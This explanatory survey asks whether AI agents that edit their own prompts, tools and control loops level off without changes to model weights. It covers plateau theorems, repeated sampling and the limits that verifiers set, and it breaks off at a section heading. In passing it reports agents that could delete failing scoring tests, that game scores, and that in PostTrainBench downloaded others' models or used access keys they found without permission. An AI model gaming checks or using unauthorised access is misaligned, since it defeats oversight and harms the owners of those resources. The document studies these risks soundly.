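# Whether AI agents that improve their own prompts and scaffolds level off without changes to model weights

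## Changing an AI agent without retraining its model

An AI agent is a trained model, now usually a large language model, together with the software that lets it act. The model takes in text and returns text. The software gives it instructions, runs the commands it writes, returns the results and stops when the job is done. Training sets the model's weights, the numbers inside it, which are normally frozen once training ends. Changing them again takes training data, a lot of computing power and access to the weights, which many people who build agents do not have. The software is ordinary code and plain text that a programmer can edit in an afternoon, and since about 2023 researchers have been getting agents to edit it themselves.

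Engineers call this surrounding software the scaffold or the harness. Lilian Weng (2026), in *Harness Engineering for Self-Improvement*, uses "harness" for everything that governs how the model plans, calls tools, manages its context, stores its work and evaluates results. Ren, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems*, prefer "scaffold" to stress the parts that can be modified. They treat an agent as a model with weights θ coupled to a scaffold Σ. Retraining changes θ, whereas an agent that improves itself without retraining repeatedly edits its own Σ and leaves θ unchanged.

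### Inside a coding agent

In a hypothetical example, a user reports that a date-handling library gives the wrong weekday for 29 February, and the programmer who maintains the library hands the report to a coding agent. Weng observes that the main coding agents, including Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, have settled on much the same core interface, so the agent in this example can represent most of them.

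At each step, the model receives the conversation so far and produces the next piece, which is often a request to use a tool. It is the only part of the agent that stays the same in everything described below.

The software puts the same text, called the system prompt, before every task. It may contain instructions to keep edits small or to follow the project's style. Changing the prompt just means writing a new sentence, such as "reproduce the bug with a short script before you touch the code".

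Tools are the functions that the model may call. The two basic ones are a shell, which runs commands and returns their output, and a file editor. Weng's list for current coding agents is much longer and includes file search, web search, version control and the ability to start further agents. Small details of a tool matter a lot. A common kind of editing tool replaces a passage only if the model quotes it exactly, so one wrong space makes the edit fail. A revised tool could return the closest lines in the file instead of a bare error message, which would give the model what it needs to try again.

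An agent's memory can also change without retraining. A model can process only a limited amount of text at once, and a frozen model retains nothing between tasks. Long tasks produce logs, error traces and old drafts that far exceed this limit, so agents save what they need to files and read it back later. Adding one line to such a file, such as "run this project's tests with the clock set to UTC", can save the agent a lot of unnecessary work on the next task.

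The control loop is the code that connects these parts. It sends the conversation to the model, carries out the tool call, appends the result, and repeats. In the simplest version, the loop ends when the model outputs a completion message. A better version might then run the tests and send any failures back to the model, up to three times, before ending.

The example involves two separate sets of tests. The project's own tests are files in the library, and the agent may run them and add to them, for example by writing a test for 29 February. The second set scores the agent's work and is kept where the agent can't access it. These scoring tests are one example of a verifier, which is anything that decides whether an answer or a change is good. In other settings, the verifier may be a proof checker, a scoring program or another model. A person could improve the scoring tests here by adding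 the years 1900, which had no leap day, and 2000, which had one. If the agent could edit these tests, the easiest way for it to get full marks would be to delete any test it failed. Weng thinks the evaluator and the permission controls should probably sit outside the loop that changes the harness, to prevent this kind of cheating.

The boundaries between a harness's parts are a matter of convention. *HarnessX* (2026), a framework for assembling and adapting harnesses, divides them into nine parts that a user or the system can swap independently.

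### How an agent revises its own scaffold

Most of the systems in this field run some version of the same cycle.

1. Run the agent, with its present scaffold, on a batch of tasks and keep a full log of each attempt.
2. Read the logs, especially the failures, and look for causes that recur.
3. Propose a change to the scaffold that should remove one of those causes.
4. Run the changed agent on tasks and score it.
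5. Keep the change if the score holds up, discard it if not, and start again.

The improver, which some papers call the meta agent, is the component that reads the logs and proposes changes. It can be the same frozen model with different instructions, or another, stronger model. In the second case, "self-improvement" is a loose term, because a different model is proposing the changes.

Weng describes a 2026 system named Self-Harness that follows the cycle closely. It groups failures by cause as well as symptom, since two runs can both time out for different reasons, such as one agent waiting for a keypress that never came and another rereading the same file. The model that did the tasks then proposes narrow edits, using the parts of the harness it may edit, the groups of failures, a record of behaviour that already works and summaries of earlier attempts. The system tests each edit on two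 sets of tasks, one to check whether the weakness is gone and another to check whether something else has broken, and accepts the edit only if neither score falls.

Weng calls the second set "held-out", but strictly, a held-out set plays no part in choosing between changes, and this one decides which edits are kept. With enough rounds, some edits will pass because they happen to suit its tasks. Measuring how much the agent has really improved requires another set that the loop never uses.

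Designs differ in what they keep and in what they let the agent edit. The Darwin Gödel Machine, for example, keeps a pool of earlier versions and can branch off from any of them. In Weng's view, the part being edited has progressed over the years from instruction prompts to structured context, then to the workflow, the harness code and finally the code of the optimizer, which is the improver itself.

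The scores usually come from public benchmarks, which are fixed collections of tasks with automatic marking. A few are used often in work on coding agents. In SWE-bench, an agent tries to fix real issues from open-source Python projects, and each project's tests check the fix. Polyglot is a set of difficult programming exercises in six languages. In Terminal-Bench, an agent tries to complete jobs at the command line, such as building software or configuring a server, and tests check the outcome.

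Scaffold edits can raise these scores substantially. According to Weng, the Darwin Gödel Machine raised a frozen Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score from 20% to 50% on SWE-bench Verified, a human-checked subset of SWE-bench that still has known flaws. But it started from a simple scaffold, which leaves many easy improvements to make.

### Retrying, rewriting, remembering and retraining

A rise in score can come about in ways that have little to do with each other, and the literature often runs them together.

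The simplest method is to let the agent try again. If it makes ten attempts at each bug, such as the 29 February bug, and keeps one that passes the tests, it will fix more bugs than with one attempt. The agent itself doesn't change. In the blog post *Recursive Self-Improvement*, Schmid argues that however often an agent edits code and reruns a test, only the answer has improved if the next task starts with the same agent.

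Rewriting the scaffold does last. Once the editing tool returns the closest matching lines, every later task runs through a different system.

Stored experience also lasts, but it accumulates in memory files while the code that reads and writes them stays the same. Weng draws a similar distinction when she describes Meta Context Engineering, a method that separates the mechanism for managing context from the context itself. A Carnegie Mellon thesis, *The Limits of Prompt-Based Self-Improvement in Language Model Agents* (2026), studies a demanding form of the problem, in which the agent meets each task only once, so it can't retry and has to carry lessons forward. Many real deployments are similar, because a wrong action has consequences and can't be undone.

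Updating the weights means training the model, for example on logs of its own successful runs. Ren and colleagues describe this as slower but more stable, because the improvement is stored in the model and applies to many kinds of task. Scaffold changes are typically faster and easier to reverse, for example by restoring the old file if a new prompt works badly.

An agent can improve by retrying, rewriting and remembering without changing its model's weights, whereas training changes them. In *SIA*, Hebbar and colleagues (2026) complain that research on these two approaches has split into largely separate camps, and they built a system that uses both. *HarnessX* also connects the two by using the scored record from each run of the agent as training data for the model.

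Ways of changing an agent without retraining its model are harder to tell apart in an experiment than in theory. For example, an agent might rewrite its control loop to call the model five times per task and take the most common answer. This is a lasting change to its scaffold, but most of the gain may come from the extra attempts, which a person could have added without any self-improvement by the agent.

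### Why people expected a take-off, or a stall

The idea that a machine might improve itself long predates language models. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, the British statistician I. J. Good (1965) imagined a machine that far surpasses any human in every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design a better one, and Good expected an "intelligence explosion" to follow.

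He offered no mechanism, but researchers later built some. An early one was EURISKO, a program that Douglas Lenat wrote around 1980, which stored its rules of thumb as code that it could rewrite and test. In present terms, it had an improver, but its user served as the verifier. Ren and colleagues, following an old criticism by Jürgen Schmidhuber, note that its success depended heavily on the user, who interpreted the output and removed unproductive rules.

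Weng traces the phrase "recursive self-improvement", in the sense of an AI using its intelligence to improve the machinery that produces that intelligence, to the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky in 2008. Yudkowsky's *Sustained Strong Recursion* (2008) makes a distinction that is useful for scaffolds, between improving once and improving in a way that compounds, and illustrates it with an example about money. A man who earns $100,000 a year buys a $10,000 bond that pays $500 a year, and spends the $500. His cumulative earnings after t years rise from 100,000 × t to 100,500 × t. He has used his earnings to raise his earning rate once, but his cumulative earnings still grow linearly. If he reinvests the interest, his bond holding grows at a rate proportional to its size, dy/dt = A × y, which gives exponential growth. With $100,000 in bonds at 5% and 80% of the interest reinvested, the holding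 grows as 100,000 × e^(0.04t).

Yudkowsky's software equivalent of the single bond is a self-optimizing compiler. A compiler translates source code into a program that a machine can run. A good compiler applied to its own source code produces a faster compiler. That faster compiler, applied to the same source, produces the same program again, only sooner. In the comments below the essay, he adds that a process applied to itself can get stuck "for a billion years" if its output is flat or bounded. According to a LessWrong summary of another of his essays from December 2008, a process good at developing other processes should either flatline or "FOOM", his word for a runaway, when applied to itself.

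The economist Robin Hanson objected in the same comments that growth factors can reinforce one another in a loop without growth accelerating, so people need to define "recursive" before arguing about it. METR (2026), a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, finds that some people still use "recursive self-improvement" for any feedback in which a model's abilities help make better models, while others reserve the term for strong feedback.

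An agent with a frozen model looks much like the compiler. The same model writes every proposed change and has to work with the result. Once the prompts are clear and the tools no longer cause errors, the remaining failures may be ones this model can't avoid under any scaffold. Weng interprets a 2023 experiment this way. A program for improving code rewrote itself over several rounds, and its average results got better with GPT-4 as the model but worse with the weaker GPT-3.5. She concludes that "intelligence is still the core".

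There is a decent case that these agents might not level off. Editing a coding agent is itself a coding task, so a better coding agent should be better at editing coding agents, and the gains could compound. Harness code can also express any workflow a programmer could write, a far larger range than hand-written prompts cover, and nobody knows how many of those workflows would be useful.

The question has two parts. The first is whether the gains from changing an agent without changing its model's weights level off. The second is whether those gains could sustain acceleration by themselves, with each round making the next one larger or quicker. Even if the gains don't level off, they might not accelerate, because an agent could go on improving for years at a steady or shrinking rate. Yudkowsky's check for strong feedback was to imagine money falling from the sky and ask whether the earning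 rate goes up in response. The same check works for agents, at least as a thought experiment in which an agent is given today the scaffold it would otherwise reach after fifty rounds. The test is whether it then finds further improvements faster than it did before.

Weng expects near-term self-improvement to begin in the harness rather than with a model rewriting its own weights. She predicts, while admitting that the forecast is hard to make, that harnesses will mature until they can run much of the research that produces better models, and that many harness improvements will eventually become part of the model. On that view, the scaffold matters mainly for its contribution to training. In *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, a late-September survey not yet peer-reviewed, Wu and colleagues (2026) find that systems can retain useful changes and, in limited settings, get better at producing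 the next ones. They find no proof so far of self-improvement that reliably speeds up.

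## What counts as a plateau, and what the formal argument for one proves

People who say that a self-improving agent levels off may mean any of four things. The score may stop rising. The score may keep rising, but by less each round. The system's reach, meaning the set of results it can attain at all with its current model and scaffold, may stop growing. Or the system may stop getting better at improving itself.

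A plateau is a stretch of a run in which further rounds bring little or no gain in score, and it can end. A ceiling is the highest score a system could reach with a given model, however long the search. Scores alone can't establish a ceiling, because a plateau may mean that the agent has reached its limit or only that it hasn't found the next useful change.

### How the four claims come apart

Suppose a team scores a coding agent on the same 100 tasks after every rewrite of its scaffold, and the score stays at 92 for five rounds. During those rounds, the agent writes itself a tool for inspecting a live database. None of the 100 tasks involves a database, so the score doesn't change, even though the agent can now fix bugs it couldn't fix before.

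If the team instead freezes the scaffold and lets the agent keep trying, the agent's reach is fixed. The number of tasks it has solved at least once can still rise for a long time, because it hasn't yet solved every task within its reach.

Shrinking gains don't imply that the score will stop rising. If an agent gains 1 point, then 1/2, then 1/3, then 1/4 and so on, on a score with no maximum, the total will eventually pass any number. The total grows very slowly, reaching about 2.9 points after ten rounds, 5.2 after a hundred and 7.5 after a thousand.

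Yudkowsky's early definition of recursive self-improvement required a system to get better at improving itself, according to *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026). This is separate from whether its score keeps rising. A system that never gets better at improving itself might still find one useful fix a week for years, and its score would rise steadily. Weekly gains might also shrink while a system is getting better at finding fixes, because the easy ones are gone.

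*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026) models self-improvement with a "reproduction number", which is how strongly a gain in research ability raises later research productivity, divided by how fast further progress gets harder. If the number is above 1, a small improvement leads to larger ones, and if it is below 1, the improvement's effects die away. In Burtsev's basic model, more money and computing power speed up progress without changing this number. So progress can be fast with no self-amplification, and a self-amplifying system can start too slowly for anyone to notice. Burtsev is describing whole research organizations that build successor models, but the distinction between speed and self-amplification applies equally to an agent editing its own prompts.

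### The arithmetic of rounds

In the simplest description of a run, each round's gain is r times the previous round's. If the first gain is g, the total after n rounds is g + gr + gr² + … + grⁿ⁻¹. When r is below 1, this total approaches g / (1 − r) and never passes it. The table assumes a first gain of 8 points on a score that has no maximum.

| r | First four gains | Total after 10 rounds | Total if the run never ends |
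|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 8, 4, 2, 1 | 16.0 | 16 |
| 0.9 | 8, 7.2, 6.5, 5.8 | 52.1 | 80 |
| 1 | 8, 8, 8, 8 | 80 | no limit |
| 1.1 | 8, 8.8, 9.7, 10.6 | 127.5 | no limit |

Suppose each round's gain is r times the previous one. At r = 0.5, all the gains add up to twice the first, and the first four rounds provide 15/16 of that total. At r = 1, the agent improves by the same amount every round forever, and above 1 its progress accelerates. Over the first few rounds, an r of 0.9 looks a lot like an r of 1, especially if the scores are noisy, even though only the run at 0.9 has a limit.

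In real runs, r varies from round to round. In the series 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, the total grows without limit even though r is below 1 in every round, because r gets closer and closer to 1. To guarantee a limit, r has to stay below some fixed number less than 1.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) draws the dividing line differently, using an elasticity, the percentage by which the speed of improvement rises when the level of technology rises by 1%. It finds that growth fizzles out below an elasticity of 1, is exponential at exactly 1, and accelerates by itself above 1. This threshold is much harder to reach than r = 1, because it concerns the percentage growth rate, whereas r compares absolute gains. Steady progress at r = 1 corresponds to an elasticity of zero. With an elasticity of 0.5, gains can run 1, 3, 5, 7, which the paper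 would class as "fizzling out" even though every round gains more than the last. Ordinary exponential growth of 5% a round has an elasticity of 1 and an r of 1.05.

### From a capped score to a ceiling

In *Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint*, Bobadilla-Suarez, Suh and Fortin (2026) give a formal argument about when self-revision must level off. They want to correct the idea that an agent is safe from runaway improvement as long as nobody has retrained its model.

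Their argument starts with a draft z₀ and a quality score V between 0 and 1. The agent revises the draft in each round t, and the authors assume that each revision raises the expected score by at least some positive amount ηₜ. After T rounds, the expected score is at least V(z₀) + η₁ + … + η_T. Since the score can't exceed 1, the gains total at most 1 − V(z₀), however many rounds the agent runs.

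An agent that starts with a score of 0.6 out of 1 can gain at most 0.4. At most 40 rounds can each add at least 0.01, so after some point every gain must be smaller than 0.01. The same reasoning works for 0.001 or any other positive threshold, so the gains must shrink to zero.

The theorem does not determine when the gains come. Those 40 rounds could all occur at the start or be scattered among thousands, and gains could stay tiny for months and then jump. The theorem also assumes that every round helps, though some edits by real agents do harm. The cap still applies to the best score so far, which never falls. The authors write about drafts of code, but the calculation is the same if z is a version of the whole agent and V is its benchmark score.

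In the next step, which the authors call the stationarity dichotomy, any fixed bound B takes the place of 1.

- If nothing the agent can produce scores above B, its gains total at most B − V(z₀) and must shrink to zero.
- If every round gains at least some fixed amount c, the score will eventually exceed any bound.

Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues interpret this to mean that self-revision levels off while the set of reachable edits stays fixed, and that it can escape the plateau only if that set keeps growing. They add that growth isn't sufficient, because the gains could shrink even as the set grows.

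The last step applies this to an agent made of frozen weights W and a scaffold C that it can rewrite. It relies on two assumptions, labeled M1 and M2. M1 is that rewriting the scaffold can extend what the agent can do without changing W. M2 is that every model has a ceiling, V*(W), that it cannot exceed with any scaffold it can construct. The corollary is that the agent levels off at or below V*(W), and that exceeding this ceiling requires changing the weights or the architecture.

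The ceiling follows from M2 alone, but M1 matters for how the agent approaches it. If a new tool can make new results reachable mid-run, the agent might level off, jump and level off again while the weights stay fixed, so an auditor who checks only the weights would miss the jump.

The authors checked their algebra in Lean, a program that verifies proofs, and they state that Lean can't establish whether M1 and M2 are true of any real agent. No measurements yet support either assumption. The paper's experiments show gains shrinking but can't identify the cause, and its proposed test, which would hold the model fixed and vary the scaffold, has not yet been run.

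### Any percentage has to level off

The algebra is correct, but the conclusion follows mostly from the cap on the score. A percentage score cannot exceed 100, so the theorem applies to strong and weak agents alike.

Suppose an agent halves its failure rate every round. Its score rises from 80% to 90%, 95% and 97.5%, so the gains are 10, 5 and 2.5 points and r is 0.5. The average number of tasks it attempts per failure rises from 5 to 10, 20 and 40, so the gains are 5, 10 and 20 and r is 2. The same agent is levelling off by the first measure and accelerating by the second. Someone who wants to leave it running unattended overnight would probably care more about the second.

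With a capped score, gains shrink whether or not reach grows. Reach affects only the level at which they stop. The dichotomy's other branch, in which the score passes every bound, can't occur because the authors define V to lie between 0 and 1.

If the score has no cap, a fixed set of reachable results no longer guarantees a plateau, because the set can contain better and better results without end, just as the set of whole numbers contains larger and larger numbers. Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues acknowledge that their proof establishes nothing without a bounded score. For scores with no maximum, such as transactions per second, they offer informal reasons to expect a plateau. The agent may overfit a fixed set of tests, the remaining errors get harder to fix, and the agent may learn to game the score. They note that gaming corrupts the measurement rather than limiting ability.

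### Whether a new scaffold can extend reach

M1 is the better supported of the two assumptions. Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues give the example of an agent stuck on a flaky test, one that passes and fails at random. The agent writes a small script that runs the test in isolation, and in later rounds it can check patches it could not verify before.

Proofs also exist for simpler cases. A deterministic model that reads inputs of limited length is only a finite automaton, a machine with a fixed number of states. In *Memory Augmented Large Language Models are Computationally Universal*, Schuurmans (2023) connected such a model to an external memory that it could read and write, and showed that the pair can simulate any algorithm without changes to the model's weights.

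Lin and Xu (2025), in *Understanding Tool-Integrated Reasoning*, distinguish three versions of reach. The loosest counts everything a model has a nonzero probability of producing. A stricter one counts only what it produces with probability at least ε. Another counts the strategies it can carry out using at most a fixed number of tokens, the chunks of text that models read and write.

They prove that adding a tool to the same model enlarges both of the stricter kinds. For the minimum-probability version, they imagine a problem whose answer depends on a random string of m bits that a tool can look up. Without the tool, the model can only guess, and succeeds with probability 2⁻ᵐ, about one in a million for 20 bits. For the budget version, they compare writing a program that checks ten million numbers, which takes a few dozen tokens, with writing out each check in prose, which would exceed any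 realistic budget.

In these proofs, people supply the memory or the tool. The proofs show that a different scaffold can extend an agent's reach, but not how often an agent would come up with such a scaffold itself. It is also hard to tell when reach has grown. Writing a new test is ordinary reasoning about code, but running it works like acquiring a tool, and Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues admit that they have no principled way to distinguish the two.

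*On The Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents* (2025) concerns guarantees that what an agent learns from sample tasks will carry over to new ones, whatever kind of tasks they are. These guarantees survive self-modification only if the whole family of predictors the agent could turn itself into has limited capacity. If that capacity keeps growing without limit, the agent could keep raising its score on a fixed set of tasks with no general guarantee that the improvement will carry over to new ones.

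### Assuming the ceiling

M2 has a more serious problem. On a percentage score it is automatically true, because any set of scores that never exceeds 100% has a least upper bound, which can be called V*(W). But V*(W) might be 100% for every model in use. On a score with no maximum, M2 is the substantive claim that no amount of scaffold rewriting will take a given model past a certain point. The corollary assumes this claim, which is the one in dispute, without proving it.

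A ceiling is informative only if it lies well below the top of the scale and moves when the model changes. Whether a ceiling meets these conditions is an empirical question, as Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues acknowledge when they call for evidence that scaffolding alone can't get past V*(W).

### A scaffold can be any program

M2 covers any scaffold "the model can construct", which is a broad class because a scaffold is ordinary code. For this reason, *Automated Design of Agentic Systems* (2024) proposed searching over whole agents written in code. A scaffold written in Python can include a chess engine, send hard questions to a stronger model over the internet, or train a new model and use that.

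Taken literally, this means the model has almost no effect on the ceiling. Lewandowski, Machado and Schuurmans (2026), in *Universal computation is intrinsic to language model decoding*, show that a language model can simulate any algorithm if it reads its own output back in the right way. For one of Meta's Llama 4 models, they found a system prompt under which it correctly carried out all 1,857 rules of a universal computer. They got the same result from untrained models with random weights.

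The random models needed separate networks, which the researchers trained to translate symbols into inputs that produced the right responses. Still, if the question is only whether *some* arrangement around the model could compute the answer, a random model does as well as a frontier one. Lewandowski and colleagues conclude that training makes a model easier to program but doesn't expand what it can compute.

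Defining the ceiling by what a model "can construct" works only if the definition includes a limit on effort. A model that samples its text usually gives every possible next token some probability, however small, so in principle it could produce any program by chance. Under Lin and Xu's loosest version of reach, it can therefore construct everything. The ceiling depends on the model only if it is defined by what that model is likely to find within a given budget.

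Agents can already train other models with some success. In *PostTrainBench*, Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) gave agents a small base model, internet access and ten hours on one graphics processor to train it for a chosen benchmark. The best agent raised the average score from 7.5% to 23.2%, compared with 51.1% for the versions that the models' developers trained. The later *TrainExplorer* (2026) reached 39.0% with agents running on GLM-5.2. The same model reached only 31.7% inside Claude Code, so a better scaffold around a frozen model made it better at training other models.

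The trained models had at most about four billion parameters, so nobody has shown an agent overtaking its own model this way. M2 still has a clear loophole. Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues do observe that a scaffold allowed to write to W escapes their bound. But an agent that trains a *separate* model and then calls it never writes to W, so its weights formally remain frozen and V*(W) has to cover whatever the new model can do.

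For "bounded by the model" to mean anything, a test has to rule out several things.

- The agent must not train other models or call any besides its own. Training a helper and using it belongs with the methods that change weights.
- It must not import finished solutions. Some agents in PostTrainBench downloaded models that others had already trained instead of training their own, and some used access keys they had come across to generate data without permission.
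- Its tools need a fixed starting list, because a chess engine plays just as well whichever model starts it.
- The verifier must be off limits, for the reason the deleted tests in the leap-day example made clear.
- The budget must be finite and stated, in tokens, hours or money.

That leaves the best result that a given model can find from a given starting scaffold, with a fixed set of tools and a fixed budget. This is narrower than V*(W), but an experimenter could estimate it. It depends on all of these conditions, so doubling the budget or adding one library might raise it without any change to the model.

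### A ceiling that is too far away

Even if M2 is true and every model has a real ceiling, that ceiling may not matter for years. At r = 0.99, each round's gain is 1% smaller than the last. The total gain is limited to 100 times the first, but the agent needs 69 rounds to reach half of it. Over ten rounds, such a run would be hard to distinguish from steady progress.

Gains may accelerate even when capability has a ceiling. Burtsev works through a case in which capability x has an upper limit of 1 and difficulty is 2 / (1 − x), which grows without bound as x approaches 1. If the strength of the feedback stays at 5, a figure chosen here for illustration, his reproduction number is 2.5 at x = 0, 1.25 at x = 0.5 and 0.5 at x = 0.8. It falls below 1 once x passes 0.6, so each improvement amplifies the next for the first 60% of the climb, and the frozen-weight corollary holds throughout.

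## Repeated sampling and the limits set by the checker

When an unchanged agent retries a task many times and keeps one of the answers, that answer is right only if at least one attempt succeeds and the verifier picks a successful one. These two conditions limit how much retrying can help.

### Coverage on a single task

Suppose an agent fixes the leap-day bug on 2% of its attempts, and the attempts are independent. Call this chance p. All k attempts fail with probability (1 − p)^k, so the chance that at least one succeeds is

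coverage = 1 − (1 − p)^k

If each independent attempt has a 2% chance of fixing the bug (p = 0.02), coverage, the chance that at least one attempt succeeds, is 18% for 10 attempts and 87% for 100. Every 34 further attempts roughly halve the chance that the bug is still unfixed.

Nobody knows p exactly, so evaluators run each task n times and count the c correct attempts. They then work out what share of all possible groups of k attempts, chosen from those n, contain at least one correct attempt:

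pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. With 2 correct attempts out of 10, there are 120 groups of three, and 56 of them contain only failures, so the pass@3 estimate is 1 − 56/120, or 53%. Putting c/n = 0.2 directly into the coverage formula gives 49%, and this shortcut underestimates pass@k on average. *What Fixed-Rollout pass@k Evaluations Can Identify* (Singh and Singh, 2026) traces the estimator to a 2021 paper on code generation.

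### Coverage across a benchmark

*Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, 2024) tested models that are weak by today's standards, with up to 10,000 attempts per problem. Gemma-2B, a small Google model, solved 0.02% of a set of competitive programming problems with one attempt and 7.1% with 10,000. On SWE-bench Lite, a smaller selection of SWE-bench issues, DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct solved 15.9% with one attempt and 56% with 250, while the best single-attempt system at the time solved 43%. Five attempts with the DeepSeek model solved more issues than one attempt with GPT-4o, at under a third of the cost.

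Most of their curves fit the formula c ≈ exp(a·k^b), where c is coverage, k is the number of attempts, and a and b are negative numbers fitted to the data. Coverage often rose by about the same amount each time the number of attempts grew tenfold.

That is much slower than the formula for a single task would suggest. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) reanalysed the same data and found that Llama-3-8B-Instruct solves problems from MATH, a set of competition problems, on an average of 27% of attempts. If every problem had p = 0.27, ten attempts would cover 96% of them. The real figure is 61%, because the model almost never solves 44 of the 128 problems. *Beyond Pass@k* (2025) gives an extreme example with two models that both score 50% on a single attempt. One has an even chance on every problem, so ten attempts cover 99.9% of them. The other always solves half the problems and never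 solves the rest, so its coverage stays at 50% however many attempts it makes.

The spread of difficulty also explains the shape of the curve. After k attempts, the model has probably solved the tasks where p is well above 1/k, and most of the unsolved tasks have p below 1/k. If the share of tasks with p below x is proportional to x^α for small x, the unsolved share shrinks roughly as k^(−α). *When More Sampling Hurts* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) points out that halving the unsolved share takes 2^(1/α) times as many attempts, so with α = 0.5 each halving takes four times as many attempts as the one before.

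A flat coverage curve is poor evidence of a ceiling. In one dataset that Singh and Singh studied, a model solved one grade-school maths problem in 13 of 10,000 attempts. At that rate, 16 attempts would all fail about 98% of the time, making the problem look impossible, while 1,000 attempts would include at least one success about 73% of the time. Singh and Singh prove that n attempts per task generally can't determine coverage beyond n attempts, however many tasks the benchmark has, unless the evaluator assumes something about how difficulty is spread across tasks. In their four case studies, 16 attempts per task left the failure rate at 1,000 attempts uncertain by factors ranging from 1.5 to more than 2,600.

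### When the verifier accepts wrong answers

All of this assumes that someone can recognise the right answer. Suppose instead that the tests for the leap-day bug accept every right fix and also 5% of wrong ones. Out of 1,000 attempts, about 20 are right and pass, and about 49 of the 980 wrong ones pass too, so only about 29% of accepted fixes (20 of 69) are right. More attempts produce more right and wrong accepted fixes in the same proportion.

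Iyengar gives the exact formula for an agent that submits a random accepted answer. Let a be the chance that an attempt is both right and accepted, and s the chance that it is accepted at all. After N attempts, the agent submits a right answer with probability

(a/s) × (1 − (1 − s)^N)

The first factor is the ceiling, and the second is the chance that the verifier has accepted something. In the leap-day case, a = 0.02 and s = 0.069.

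| Attempts | At least one attempt is right | The agent submits a right answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0% | 2.0% |
| 10 | 18.3% | 14.8% |
| 30 | 45.5% | 25.6% |
| 100 | 86.7% | 29.0% |
| 1,000 | almost 100% | 29.0% |

The tests' errors hardly matter when the agent makes few attempts, but after about 100 attempts, nearly all failures come from bad fixes that the tests accepted. If the tests wrongly accepted 0.5% of bad fixes instead of 5%, the ceiling on the success rate would rise to 80%. Raising p, the chance that a single attempt is correct, to 0.2 with the original tests would raise the ceiling to 83%, so it depends on the agent as well as the tests.

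Rejecting right answers is usually less harmful than accepting wrong ones. If a perfect proof checker sometimes runs out of time, the agent just has to try again. But some checkers reject whole classes of right answers. *Test-time Verification via Optimal Transport* (2025) describes a common scoring program for grade-school maths problems that looks for the words "The answer is" and marks many correct solutions wrong because they are worded differently. Wrong rejections also do more harm when the agent makes only one attempt, because there is no other answer to use. In Iyengar's data on an agent fixing SWE-bench issues, filtering single attempts through a model that judged patches cut the success rate from 32.5% to 25.1%.

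### Resampling a weak model against thin tests

Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, tested whether a weak model could match a strong one by generating programs until one passed the tests. As the verifier, they used the original tests from HumanEval and MBPP, two sets of short programming tasks. They then ran the accepted programs on much larger test suites to find out which were correct.

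One task asks for the positive numbers in a list. A model wrote a program that also converted every number to an integer, and the program passed because the original tests contained only integers. Among programs that passed, those from weaker models contained more errors like this. For some of these models, programs that passed were correct less often than GPT-4o's first attempts, so no amount of resampling could raise the models to GPT-4o's first-attempt accuracy.

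Trying again can even do harm. Stroebl and colleagues modelled Llama 3.1 8B on HumanEval by treating 58% of tasks as easy, with an 87% chance that each attempt is right, and 42% as hard, with a 13% chance. They assumed that the tests accept all right programs and a quarter of wrong ones. In this model, a single attempt is right 56% of the time, and retrying without limit until a program passes raises this only to 72%. After two rejections, the task is almost certainly hard, and a third attempt has a 15% chance of being right and a 21% chance of being wrong but passing. If accepting a wrong program does as much harm as accepting a right one does good, the agent should stop after two attempts. In Stroebl and colleagues' experiments, the best number of attempts was often below ten, even when computing power was free.

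Iyengar later measured the share of wrong programs that the HumanEval tests accept and found it highest for the strongest model, at 31% for GPT-4o against 1.5% for the much weaker Vicuna-7B. This doesn't contradict Stroebl and colleagues, who compared the share of accepted programs that are wrong, which also depends on how many wrong programs the model writes. For example, if a model is right 90% of the time and the tests accept 31% of its wrong programs, 97% of its accepted programs are correct. If a model is right 10% of the time and the tests accept 1.5% of its wrong programs, only 88% are correct. As an agent improves, it makes fewer errors, but a fixed set of tests misses a larger share of them.

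These are small tasks with human-written tests, and the models are old. But the argument about the ceiling applies whenever the verifier accepts some wrong answers, including when developers train the next model on the accepted answers.

### Producing an answer and recognising it

The generation-verification gap is the difference between coverage and the accuracy of the answers a system returns. Brown and colleagues found that increasing the number of attempts from 100 to 10,000 raised Llama-3-8B-Instruct's coverage on MATH from 82.9% to 98.4%. Over the same range, the best accuracy from majority voting or reward models (models trained to score answers) rose only from 40.5% to 41.4%.

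Bay and Yearick explain why voting over more attempts stops improving accuracy. With enough attempts, the most common answer in the sample will be the model's most likely answer. If that answer is wrong, more attempts only make voting more likely to choose it. They examined 256 attempts by a small Llama model at each of 500 MATH problems. At least one attempt was right for 88% of the problems, but the most common answer was right for only 45%, and that share had mostly stopped rising by 64 attempts.

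Better selection can close much of the gap, at least in some subjects. *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* (2025) introduced Weaver, which combines the scores of many unreliable verifiers. According to Iyengar, picking the answer with the highest Weaver score gets 86% to 93% on those 500 MATH problems, compared with about 81% when model judges pick. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, Weaver gets about 43%, worse than asking one judge once.

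Adding more checks of the same kind often achieves little. Iyengar compared a single judge's verdict with a majority of nine verdicts, drawn from a pool of eight model judges. Using the majority added 4.8 percentage points on GPQA with 64 candidate answers, but essentially nothing on MATH, because a third of the wrong answers there fooled at least six of the eight judges. *Verification Trap* (2026) reports that, on programming tasks containing a false premise, raising the number of tests the verifier wrote from 5 to 30 hardly changed how often it chose a wrong program over a right one. The extra tests presumably shared the same mistake. In *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (2026), a verifier caught more wrong solutions as it broke them into finer pieces, but the improvement then levelled off.

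A verifier that makes different mistakes from the model helps more. *Oracle Gap and Signal Fidelity* (2026) cites a 2025 comparison in which checking across model families worked better the less the two models resembled each other. The best verifiers are those that can't be fooled, such as a proof checker or, for an agent searching for faster programs, an exact measurement of their speed.

### Workers that fail on the same tasks

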